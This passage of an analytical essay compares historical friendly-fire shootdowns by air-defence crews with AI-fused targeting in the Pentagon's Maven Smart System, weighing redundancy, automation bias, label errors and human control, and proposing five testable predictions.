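| Airborne command element, an officer who could stop an attack | Radio calls about the intercept | Did not intervene because he thought the pilots had not yet committed to attack |

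The lead pilot was the first to misidentify the helicopters. He asked the wingman to confirm that they were Hinds, and the wingman replied "Tally two". The wingman later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, but two of the military's inquiries concluded that the lead pilot could reasonably have taken the reply as agreement. A third investigator thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered. On either account, the wingman's check added almost no protection.

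The AWACS screens showed friendly aircraft, but the crew failed to pass this on, much as the correct identification stayed aboard USS Sides in 1988. Better agreement between the displays would not have fixed this, because the AWACS crew already had the correct information.

Scott Snook's book about the shootdown, *Friendly Fire*, attributes the crew's failure to a weak team and diffuse responsibility. The contents list published by the bookseller Fishpond includes the heading "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is", and Snook ends the chapter with the "fallacy" of social redundancy. The crew's division of work supports him. One controller handled aircraft traveling to and from the zone, another handled aircraft inside it, and the senior director supervised both. The helicopters passed from the first controller's area into the second's, so each controller could have assumed the other was looking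 after them.

Diffuse responsibility is not the only explanation. The military's accident board also found that people did not know the procedures, and Leveson, Allen and Storey analyzed the shootdown as a failure of control at every level of the organization. The daily flight schedule listed the helicopters' times only "as required", and the helicopters' radios were on a different frequency from the fighters', so their crews could not hear the attack developing. Several watchers were not enough in this case, but a single controller with the same gaps in training and information might also have said nothing.

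A week earlier, a second person had stopped an attack. An officer serving as airborne command element heard F-15 pilots preparing to engage an Iraqi aircraft. He judged that it was outside the no-fly zone and worried that it might be bait for a trap. He told the pilots to stop, and when they did not respond at first, he kept trying and finally ordered them back to their patrol point or to base. He had considered the aircraft's position relative to the boundary, which the pilots had misjudged, and he had clear authority to stop them.

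On April 14, the officer in the same post also heard the intercept, but he was surprised by how quickly the pilots fired. They were supposed to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to him but had not. GAO thought it hard to predict whether a report would have changed the outcome. It would at least have required him to make a decision. Without one, he had to judge from overheard radio calls when to step in.

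### Can redundancy make people careless?

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the general case against relying on extra people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). He was writing about nuclear sites, after the September 11, 2001, attacks had led to calls for more guards. He warned that extra guards could reduce security in three ways. They may share a weakness, such as a traitor who knows all their plans. Each may make less effort because others are present. And people who feel well protected may take more risks. In air defense, a commander might take more risk by allowing more fighters into a missile zone because several crews were checking each track.

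In Sagan's simple model of loafing, one guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers each guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on that assumption, and compared it with models in which each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their failures are otherwise independent.

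| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a sixth guard makes the whole force useless. In Bunn's alternatives, extra guards either add little after the third or fourth, or bring the force close to complete success. Bunn considered Sagan's version less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not believe that individual effort falls to zero. He also noted that nobody had published data on how strong the effect was.

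In the Berlin experiments, having a partner reduced full checks by about 25% in the 2016 study, from 78% of diagnoses to 59%, and reduced the failures each person found by the same proportion in the 2018 experiments. That is a larger loss than Sagan or Bunn assumed for a second person. But checking a screen is different from guarding a building, and results from pairs do not show how a group of five or six would behave.

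Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a generic security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. The simulation shows that the mechanisms could make a system worse under the model's assumptions, but it doesn't measure how strong they are in a real crew.

Bunn also argued that extra people can make each individual more effective. Guards who might run away if they expected to be overwhelmed may stand and fight as part of a larger force. A larger force can also spare enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. A bigger air defense crew can likewise assign one person solely to questioning track identities, while the few people in a Patriot van have to do that along with their other jobs.

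### Separate evidence and separate duties

A less accurate second observer can help more than an accurate one if its errors have different causes from the first observer's. Suppose the second observer wrongly confirms one friendly sortie in 100 as a missile, ten times the first observer's rate, but the two share no causes of error. Together they would mislabel about 0.4 of the 41,000 sorties, and 95.6% of the missile labels they agreed on would be right. If both observers were as accurate as the first but had a tenth of their errors in common, only 68.5% of those labels would be right.

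That source could be a different type of radar, a pilot who can see the contact, or a controller who is talking to its crew, but it must not be the first observer's report returning by another route. Requiring its confirmation would still let some attackers through. If it failed to confirm one attacker in ten, about one of the nine missiles would get through.

Crew members who share one display can still make independent judgments. The second person could write down a contact's altitude and likely identity before hearing the first person's opinion. This would prevent copying but would not reveal faults in the displayed data. Recording who checked each track, and reviewing those records with each person afterward, would apply the lesson of the 2018 experiments. Crews might make quick checks just to have them recorded, so reviewers would need to look at the errors people caught as well as the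 number of checks.

After the Black Hawk shootdown, the military made several changes of this kind. Commanders put helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and required verbal confirmation that each aircraft's Mode 4 worked before it entered the zone. They also defined the AWACS crew's duties more precisely. A fighter pilot could now learn about the helicopters from the schedule or by radio, even if everyone on the AWACS stayed silent.

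## Where is AI already fusing and labelling targets?

The main example is the Maven Smart System, software that puts data from many sensors on one map, uses machine learning to mark possible targets, and helps users choose weapons to strike them. More than 100,000 people in the U.S. military use it, and NATO has its own version. Public accounts of Maven mostly describe ground targets in drone and satellite images and contain little about identifying aircraft. In the best-known accuracy figures, from 2024, human analysts did better than the software. The best-documented misidentification of the 2026 war with Iran, a U.S. strike on a school in Minab, seems to have started with an outdated database entry, not a model's mistake.

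### From a yellow box to a strike

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied early detection algorithms. According to Lawfare, users at first saw the detections in the programs they already used to view drone footage. From 2018, the project's staff worked with several organizations on a dedicated platform, including the Johns Hopkins laboratory that had invented the Navy's CEC network. A version by the data company Palantir largely won out and became the Maven Smart System.

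"Maven" can mean either the models that detect objects or the platform where people view and use the detections. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and label | Marks possible targets in live drone or satellite video with a yellow box | Reviews and validates the label |
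| Combine | Shows video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Moves between sources and compares them |
| Analyze | Answers questions through a language model and looks for patterns in thousands of detections | Decides how far to rely on the answer |
| Recommend | Ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, using time, distance and fuel | Selects one |
| Strike | Passes on the order and shows video of the result | Gives the order and reviews the effects |

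CSIS says Maven "fuses" its sources, but it describes a shared map, not a calculation like the one in NATO's identification process, which combines sources into one identity. If the software doesn't do this calculation, a user who sees a yellow box and an intercepted radio signal in the same place must judge whether both come from the same object. CSIS also doesn't mention a confidence score beside the box, so it is unclear whether users can tell a near-certain detection from a doubtful one.

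Accounts differ on whether Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven, proposes targets. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. The practical difference depends on how much checking a point of interest receives before it becomes a target. The Brennan Center writes that the Pentagon reportedly also uses AI to rank targets and assess whether striking them is legal.

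A person still has to order the strike. At a congressional hearing in September, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn argued that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She was concerned that the person might lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

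The pace of strikes in the Iran war shows why review time is a concern, but it does not prove that nobody checked the targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If one reviewer spent ten minutes on each target, the reviews would take 57 hours of work a day, which five people on 12-hour shifts could do. The first day, with more than 1,000 targets, would have needed about 14 people.

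Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires. Its proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include Patriot. Five seconds is also very little time, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have had a minute and still misidentified it.

### How far the system has spread

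The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every U.S. combatant command uses it. NATO bought its version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

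These totals do not measure how many people see any one target. But according to Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, users get a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace", so a label could reach many of them at once. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Working in one system saves time, but analysts lose the chance to notice that two systems disagree.

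The Pentagon now treats Maven as a core part of Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its effort to connect all the services. That effort is a collection of linked systems with no single model of its own. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. According to an April 2025 GAO report cited by CSIS, the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide the wider effort and was not tracking progress toward concrete goals.

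Northern Command and NORAD, the U.S.-Canadian air defense command, also use Maven. In DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a spokesperson for the two commands said they wanted to broaden that use "in support of our homeland defense mission". The statement does not specify whether Maven identifies aircraft or missiles for them. Golden Dome, the planned U.S. missile shield, will need software to connect its sensors to its interceptors, but Northern Command's use of Maven is not evidence that learned models will assign identities in that software.

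### Why images and air tracks are different problems

A model that finds a truck in a drone video identifies the type of object, but not who owns it or whether attacking it is lawful. Air defense crews have the same problem when a radar signature shows an aircraft's type but not its side. Crews can also send an IFF query, although no such query exists for a building or a civilian truck. But a building stays where it is, so an analyst can often wait for a newer image, while a crew facing an incoming track cannot.

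CSIS lists ground-based radar among the sources relevant to targeting, so Maven's map may well include radar data. But CSIS describes no model that decides whether an aircraft is friendly. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes Aegis and Patriot as systems that follow fixed rules, whose behavior engineers can in principle specify completely. A learned model could take over part of their work, such as matching a radar echo to an aircraft type. It would need its own tests on aircraft, because accuracy on trucks is almost no evidence of accuracy on air tracks.

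The U.S. lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March. The headline of New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) connects the incident to AI, but the article gives no evidence that AI played a part.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Air Force Times does not give the number or types of objects in the test, or the version of the models. The software has changed since then, so these figures are better evidence of how much weather and visibility affect Maven than of its current accuracy.

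A single accuracy figure also doesn't show the false alarm rate. Two models could each find 60% of missile launchers while one mislabels ordinary vehicles as launchers ten times as often as the other. When launchers are rare, the false alarm rate largely determines what share of launcher labels are correct, as with the missile labels in the 2003 war.

CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, but the measurements it gives are mostly of speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The comparison shows a large gain in productivity but doesn't include an error rate. The smaller staff may also mean that fewer people look at each target before a strike.

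Evidence from combat is even harder to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after the military introduced AI, and found no evidence from Somalia that Maven had reduced it. But the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so comparing the periods before and after it arrived in December 2017 can't easily separate the software's effect from changes in the number of strikes or the rules for approving them.

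The military may also lack the records needed to calculate Maven's error rate in combat, which requires knowing when people used it. A senior U.S. official said that AI had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, but Central Command later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

### A vehicle in Syria and a school in Iran

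In October 2019, U.S. special forces raided Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound near Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the men inside as farm laborers on their way home. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The U.S. military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

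If Shabibi's account is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat its occupants as a threat. A test of detection accuracy would therefore have counted this case as a success. But without the detection, the commander might never have considered the vehicle.

The strike on the school in Minab on February 28, 2026, killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll. The school stood next to an Iranian naval facility, and news reports describe several missed chances to recognize it:

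1. The U.S. military had classified the building as part of a naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no connection to the official target database, The Decoder reports.
2. Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.
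3. Intelligence officers are expected to check old target data against information from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. Völkerrechtsblog writes that this check appears to have been inadequate.
4. The databases warned that information about potential targets was badly out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings to provide targets quickly, according to the sources of Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

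The label was apparently correct when someone first assigned it, but others kept copying it after the building had become a school. AI's role is less certain. Investigators examined whether Maven had contributed because the geospatial agency uses it. In March, Samaa TV reported that officials familiar with the inquiry thought human error was the more likely cause. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by early July, so Maven could still have contributed, for example if its speed left less time for checking.

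### How a learned system differs from fixed rules

A machine-learning model contains a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts until the model's answers match thousands of labeled examples. Nobody can read the weights, as engineers can read a fixed rule, and list the objects that the model will get wrong.

Batteries with identical rules already shared flaws in 2003. Copies of a model with the same weights also share flaws, because they give the same answer to the same image. Sites with different cameras or viewing angles may still get different answers, so their errors may not match completely. The main change since 2003 is that engineers have to find shared flaws by testing the model rather than by reading rules.

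Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that relatively small changes in a statistical AI's inputs can produce substantially different outputs. The output of a fixed rule can also change abruptly, for instance when an aircraft's speed passes 500 knots, but engineers know where that threshold is.

Developers can send new weights to the whole force at once. Stanley said of Maven's algorithms that "we're pushing them out". An update can correct an error everywhere, which the separate services never managed with their older air defense software. It can also introduce an error everywhere, even if average accuracy improves, as in this invented example:

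| | Trucks mislabeled, of 1,000 | Ambulances mislabeled, of 50 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| New model | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The new model makes fewer errors in total but mislabels five times as many ambulances. Testers would notice this only if they scored ambulances separately. Sending the update to a few units first would also let testers compare the two models on the same images.

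Suppose a model mislabels 10% of objects, and analysts reviewing its labels correct half of the errors and change nothing else. The reviewed labels are then wrong for 5% of objects. If engineers score the model against these labels, it will appear to be 95% accurate when it is only 90% accurate. A new model trained on them would also learn the errors that the analysts missed. CSIS confirms that people validate Maven's labels but does not say whether those labels are then used for training. A fair test would need labels from people who had not seen the model's answers, preferably based on better evidence than the image the model used.

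Confidence scores have a similar weakness. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it correctly labels about 90% of the objects it scores at 90%, but calibration can fail in unfamiliar conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly in Russia or Germany. It warns that such a model can be wrong even when its confidence scores are high. Maven's developers trained its models for Somalia on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, which reduces the problem there but does not prepare the models for Iran.

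An inaccurate confidence score does more harm when software combines it with other evidence. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that a vehicle is a launcher, or odds of 19 to 1, but in this region such scores are right only 70% of the time. An intercepted signal then multiplies the odds of a launcher by four. The software calculates odds of 76 to 1, which is a 1.3% chance of error, when the true chance of error is almost 10%.

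An AI system's outputs can also be reused as inputs. CSIS describes a Palantir demonstration in which Maven took in detections from drone sensors and passed them to an AI agent, which recommended next steps. If a language model read the detections and reported a pattern of military vehicles at a depot, an analyst who took that report as confirmation of one of the detections would be counting the same observation twice. Maven could prevent this by showing which detections each summary is based on, much as a data link could carry the observations behind a label.

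Using several language models would not necessarily reduce errors. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the department will never again depend on a single language model, but he was concerned about supply after a contract dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude had been the only language model in Maven. A second company's model would catch errors only if someone ran both and investigated their disagreements, and both could still be wrong if they read the same faulty detections.

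### The case for using more evidence

The best argument for AI fusion is that without it, people ignore most of the available evidence. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. Stanley adds that people who stare at screens for 16 hours get tired and miss things. Software doesn't get tired, and it can search footage that nobody would otherwise have watched.

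More evidence can reduce errors considerably. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or a truck, and each source is three times as likely to report a launcher if the vehicle is one than if it is a truck. If an analyst has time to check two independent sources and both report a launcher, the chance of error is 10%. If software combines four independent sources that all report a launcher, the chance falls to about 1%. But if all four reports come from one image, they count as a single source, and the chance of error is 25%.

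Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is critical of autonomous weapons, accepts part of this argument. It calls Maven the clearest example of automation that improves accuracy and reduces analysts' errors. But it gives no error rate, and the study it cites for Maven's speed came out in 2016, the year before Maven began. The claim is plausible, particularly for objects that analysts would never have had time to look for. For objects that both people and software examined, the 2024 figures are evidence against it.

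Minab partly supports the case for fusion, because software that connected the analyst's 2019 note to the target database, or compared the database entry with a recent image, could have revealed the discrepancy. But commanders chose to bypass warnings already in the databases, so they might have bypassed another alert too. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify target intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This will add an independent check if the software examines new imagery, but not if it only rereads the database that contained the old label.

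## How far do the air defense cases predict failures of AI-fused targeting?

The air defense cases give good reason to expect that people who share an AI-fused picture will sometimes all accept the same wrong label. They are poor evidence of how often this will happen, because investigators study shootdowns that happened and seldom those that someone prevented. They also don't show that sharing is the main danger, since two of the deadliest mistakes since 2010 came from launchers with little or no connection to a wider air picture.

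### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from analogy has four premises:

1. Units that share a system also share a source of error.
2. People treat agreement between those units as confirmation.
3. If somebody disagrees, the objection rarely reaches the decision in time.
4. AI-fused pictures have the same features, and far more people use them.

If all four premises hold, one wrong label can lead to many wrong strikes, and having many people see the label will not help much. The earlier cases support the first three premises unevenly.

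| Case | Who held the wrong label | Did agreement add confidence? | Who had better information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Much of the crew, and headquarters in Bahrain | Probably | Sailors on USS Sides; the cruiser's own computer |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | One pilot, whose wingman acted on it | Perhaps, through an ambiguous reply | The radar plane's crew |
| Tornado, 2003 | One battery | No | Possibly other units |
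| F/A-18, 2003 | Two batteries and their headquarters | Yes | Units that knew about false tracks |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | One cruiser | No, but silence counted as consent | People on the carrier |

A flaw can exist in every unit and still cause an error in only one, so the first premise could hold even though the Tornado and Gettysburg errors stayed with the unit that made them. Other Patriot batteries presumably used the same broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, so any of them might have fired if the Tornado had descended toward it. Similarly, a flaw in a widely used AI model could look like a series of unrelated mistakes, in different places and months apart.

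The second premise rests mainly on the F/A-18 shootdown, where matching reports made operators more certain that they were seeing a missile. But the next day, the same battery's commanders held fire when their screen filled with supposed missiles. A recent failure seems to make people trust matching reports less, but most users of an AI system will not have just watched it fail.

The third premise looks well supported, since in most of these cases somebody had information that could have helped. But the choice of cases distorts this premise more than the others, because when an objection succeeds there is no shootdown and usually no inquiry. Suppose that crews are about to take 100 wrong shots. Whether objections stop 90 of them or only ten, investigators examine the shootdowns that remain and find that no objection worked in any of them. The inquiries would therefore read alike whether a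 force corrects most of its mistakes or very few.

The record includes a few prevented shots, such as the one Alpha Battery's officers withheld in 2003. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War. No one has published a count of such episodes, so "rarely" in the third premise is a guess.

The fourth premise's claim about scale is sound, given how many people use the Maven Smart System. Its claim about the features is less certain, because public accounts of Maven don't establish how users react when others accept a label.

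### Who draws the analogy

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) makes the broadest case. It catalogs 28 air defense systems and studies four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. It calls human control of such systems "meaningless" in two senses. Operators often lack the time and knowledge to deliberate about a target, and being in control means less than it used to because successive upgrades have moved more of the work to the machine. It also argues that states have come to treat this reduced human role as normal without openly debating it, which could undercut the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

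They set three conditions for real control. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses; understand the situation around them; and be able to scrutinize the system's output, for example by checking it against outside sources. An AI-fused picture makes the last condition hard to meet, because fusion takes in the sources that an operator would otherwise use as a check.

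Bode and Watts show that control can fail, and they limit their claim to "some situations". Their evidence is a catalog of features and four systems that were involved in disasters, so it can't show how often control works.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts more weight on the organization that uses the machine. It compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which has a similar range of settings, from labeling every track by hand to firing without human action. The Army made automatic engagement Patriot's default and taught crews to trust it. The Navy favored human decisions and had several sailors work on identifying a track even in automatic modes. Both approaches ended in a mistaken shootdown, so the study concludes that neither protects a force by itself. It recommends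 qualification standards for users, consistent design, and a review of the rules whenever the technology changes.

The study's comparison is useful because it holds the technology roughly constant, but it oversimplifies the Vincennes case. It says Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft and the crew failed to recognize this. The ship's computer had a civilian IFF code and a track showing the aircraft climbing, but Bode and Watts note that Aegis could not determine aircraft types. The crew misread or misused data rather than overruling a correct identification by the system.

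The study came out in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18. It quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that warned crews their IFF might be faulty, but also told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Gettysburg's crew made much the same assumption 33 years later. This supports the study's main point, because an organization's rules can determine what a missing label means long before a contact appears without one.

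Hawley blames poor training and misplaced trust. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever setting the crew has chosen. But he does not oppose automation, and thinks defending against a mass missile attack requires it. He wants users to accept that the system makes mistakes, and to learn from hard cases when to trust it. He is also wary of developers who assume that newer technology makes the old lessons irrelevant.

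Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Hawley's report, studied the same Patriot shootdowns. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes his 2016 conclusion that fully autonomous weapons carry "a qualitatively different degree of risk" from weapons that keep a person in the loop. He thought a person could often authorize each target without much delay, because the weapon would still steer itself. Human authorization protects against a machine that fires on its own mistake, but it protects less against a wrong label in an AI-fused picture, because the person may have only that picture to go on.

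### How readily people follow wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones in pictures by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft.

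In most rounds an adviser then gave its own identification, which was as likely to be wrong as right. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Participants could keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge produced overconfidence. But changing an answer is not always a sign of bias, since half of the advice was correct. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice pictures, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser.

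A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), is the best evidence against assuming that soldiers will simply defer to AI. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first experiment. On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, and the results were adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 8% and 18%.

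The reason for the gap is less clear. West Point teaches cadets about AI, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. However, they tested the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret as evidence that distrust is the more common problem, because the count seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, close to the total number of easy pictures shown with AI advice, which would be about 524 (236 cadets with five easy pictures each, four-ninths of them with advice).

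Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. But by 2003 the Army had taught Patriot crews to trust a system that testers had caught misclassifying aircraft, and such training would mislead even careful operators.

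Neither experiment showed participants several units agreeing on a label, so neither tests the second premise directly. Neither measured whether people would notice a target the AI had missed. Nobody was in danger, and cadets faced no penalty for a wrong guess.

### Launchers on their own

On January 8, 2020, an Iranian Tor-M1, a short-range missile system carried on a single vehicle, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked two bases in Iraq that housed U.S. troops, and it expected retaliation. Bode and Watts collect evidence that the operator was working nearly alone. A Tor-M1 does not normally connect to a country's wider radar network. By Iran's account, the operator tried to ask his superiors for permission but could not get through, because of jamming or heavy traffic, and had about ten seconds to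 decide.

The shootdown is strong evidence against the view that sharing is what makes these systems dangerous. The airliner was flying in a civilian corridor at an ordinary height and speed, and a display of known civilian traffic could have identified it. Similarly, in July 2014 a Buk missile launcher destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. According to Dutch investigators, the launcher was operating without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. Together these two launchers killed 474 people, compared with 290 on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. The totals are not error rates, but they show that disconnecting units from the network does not make them safe.

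Isolation was only part of the problem in the case of Flight 752, though. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said the unit had received several warnings over the network that cruise missiles were on their way. The operator then mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. If this account is right, the operator applied the wrong label himself, but the network warnings had led him to expect a cruise missile, and the link that might have corrected his mistake failed. The details need caution because Hajizadeh had an interest in blaming one man's error and a communications fault.

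Alarms of this kind precede many wrong shots. The Gettysburg fired after hours of real attacks. The three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 went down amid attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Slayton reports that the loss of the F-16 on December 4 also followed drone and missile launches. Part of this pattern arises simply because crews shoot more during attacks and so have more chances to make mistakes. But a warning that is true for the whole force can still mislead a crew about one contact, and an AI-fused picture could send such warnings to more people than any earlier network.

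### Fixed rules, more evidence and more time

One objection to the analogy is that the older systems used fixed rules instead of learned models. Bode and Watts blur this difference when they describe the Patriot's algorithm as "trained on a data set". The British inquiry, however, described classification criteria, which somebody could have read and narrowed.

The difference weakens the analogy, but it doesn't clearly make AI safer. A learned model might have used the Tornado's whole flight and recognized an aircraft, where the Patriot's rules reacted to the start of its descent. But a learned model might also fail in an unfamiliar place. Americans for Responsible Innovation report that Maven's vision models had learned mainly from images gathered during the war in Afghanistan. When staff tried to follow refugees in Ukraine, the models were of little use until images from there were added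 to the training data. The staff noticed that failure quickly, but a model that was only slightly worse in a new region, and just as confident, would be harder to catch.

Systems with fixed rules were also hard to predict. Patriot ran on more than 3.5 million lines of code, and its makers did not foresee that neighboring radars could together create false missile tracks. Engineers could in principle trace any output of such a system, but crews in combat could not. Moving from fixed rules to learned ones is therefore a smaller change for the people using the air picture than for the engineers.

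The argument that AI can weigh more evidence is stronger. The crews that shot down the Tornado, Flight 752 and Flight 17 all lacked information that a good fused picture might have given them. In the F/A-18 and Vincennes cases, the force had correct information or a relevant warning, but people gave more weight to something else. Fusion should therefore reduce mistakes caused by missing information. It will do less to prevent those caused by a shared flaw or a misread screen, which may make up a larger share of the mistakes that remain.

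Ground targeting also allows more time, at least against buildings, for an objection to travel up the chain of command. This is a good reason to doubt the third premise for planned strikes. But extra time helps only if someone uses it to recheck the target. The outdated database entry for the school in Minab remained for years after an analyst had noted the change. There is also less time to recheck moving vehicles, and commanders who want hundreds of strikes a day can leave no time to recheck any target.

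### Five predictions

The analogy is most useful if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. The armed forces could test each of the following five predictions about AI-fused targeting in exercises where the organizers know what every object really is.

1. Units that use the same model will mislabel the same objects far more often than chance would explain, as two batteries with the same radar and software did in April 2003. The prediction fails if units with different cameras or radars make their mistakes on different objects even though they share a model. The safeguard is to keep one sensor's assessment out of the fusion and display it beside the fused label. It should be a different type of sensor, with different software.

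2. Reviewers will catch fewer wrong labels if the display shows that other units agree, even when all of them took the label from one detection. This is what seems to have happened to Echo Battery's crew. Researchers could show two groups the same wrong labels, tell one group only that several units agree, and show the other that the label has a single source. If both groups catch equally many, the prediction is wrong. If the second group catches more, designers should show the source of every label.

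3. A feed that fails on and off will cause more mistakes than one that is plainly down. The case behind this is the Gettysburg, whose crew thought that its IFF was working. Trainers could interrupt a feed in some runs and cut it completely in others, then compare how often crews treat an unlabeled friend as an enemy. An equal or lower rate with the intermittent feed would refute the prediction. The safeguard is to show users when each feed last delivered valid data.

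4. Somebody will often have the information to correct a wrong label, but the correction will not reach the person who approves the strike. This happened with the sailors on USS Sides and the radar plane's crew in 1994. Trainers could plant wrong labels and count how many of them people question, and how many of those questions arrive before the strike. The prediction fails if nearly all of them arrive. The same count would begin to fill the gap in the record of prevented mistakes. A suitable safeguard would let any user's recorded doubt suspend approval of that target until a named person answers it. This suits planned strikes better than missile defense, where a pause may let an attacker through.

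5. An approval that covers several targets, or that changes a system's general state, will sometimes release a strike that the approver did not intend. In April 2003, an order to bring launchers to ready set off the shot at the F/A-18. After an exercise, trainers could ask approvers which targets each approval released and compare the answers with the log. If people answer as accurately for group approvals as for single ones, the prediction is wrong. Otherwise, the system should require a separate act to fire at each target, with an exception for mass missile attacks that come too fast for it.
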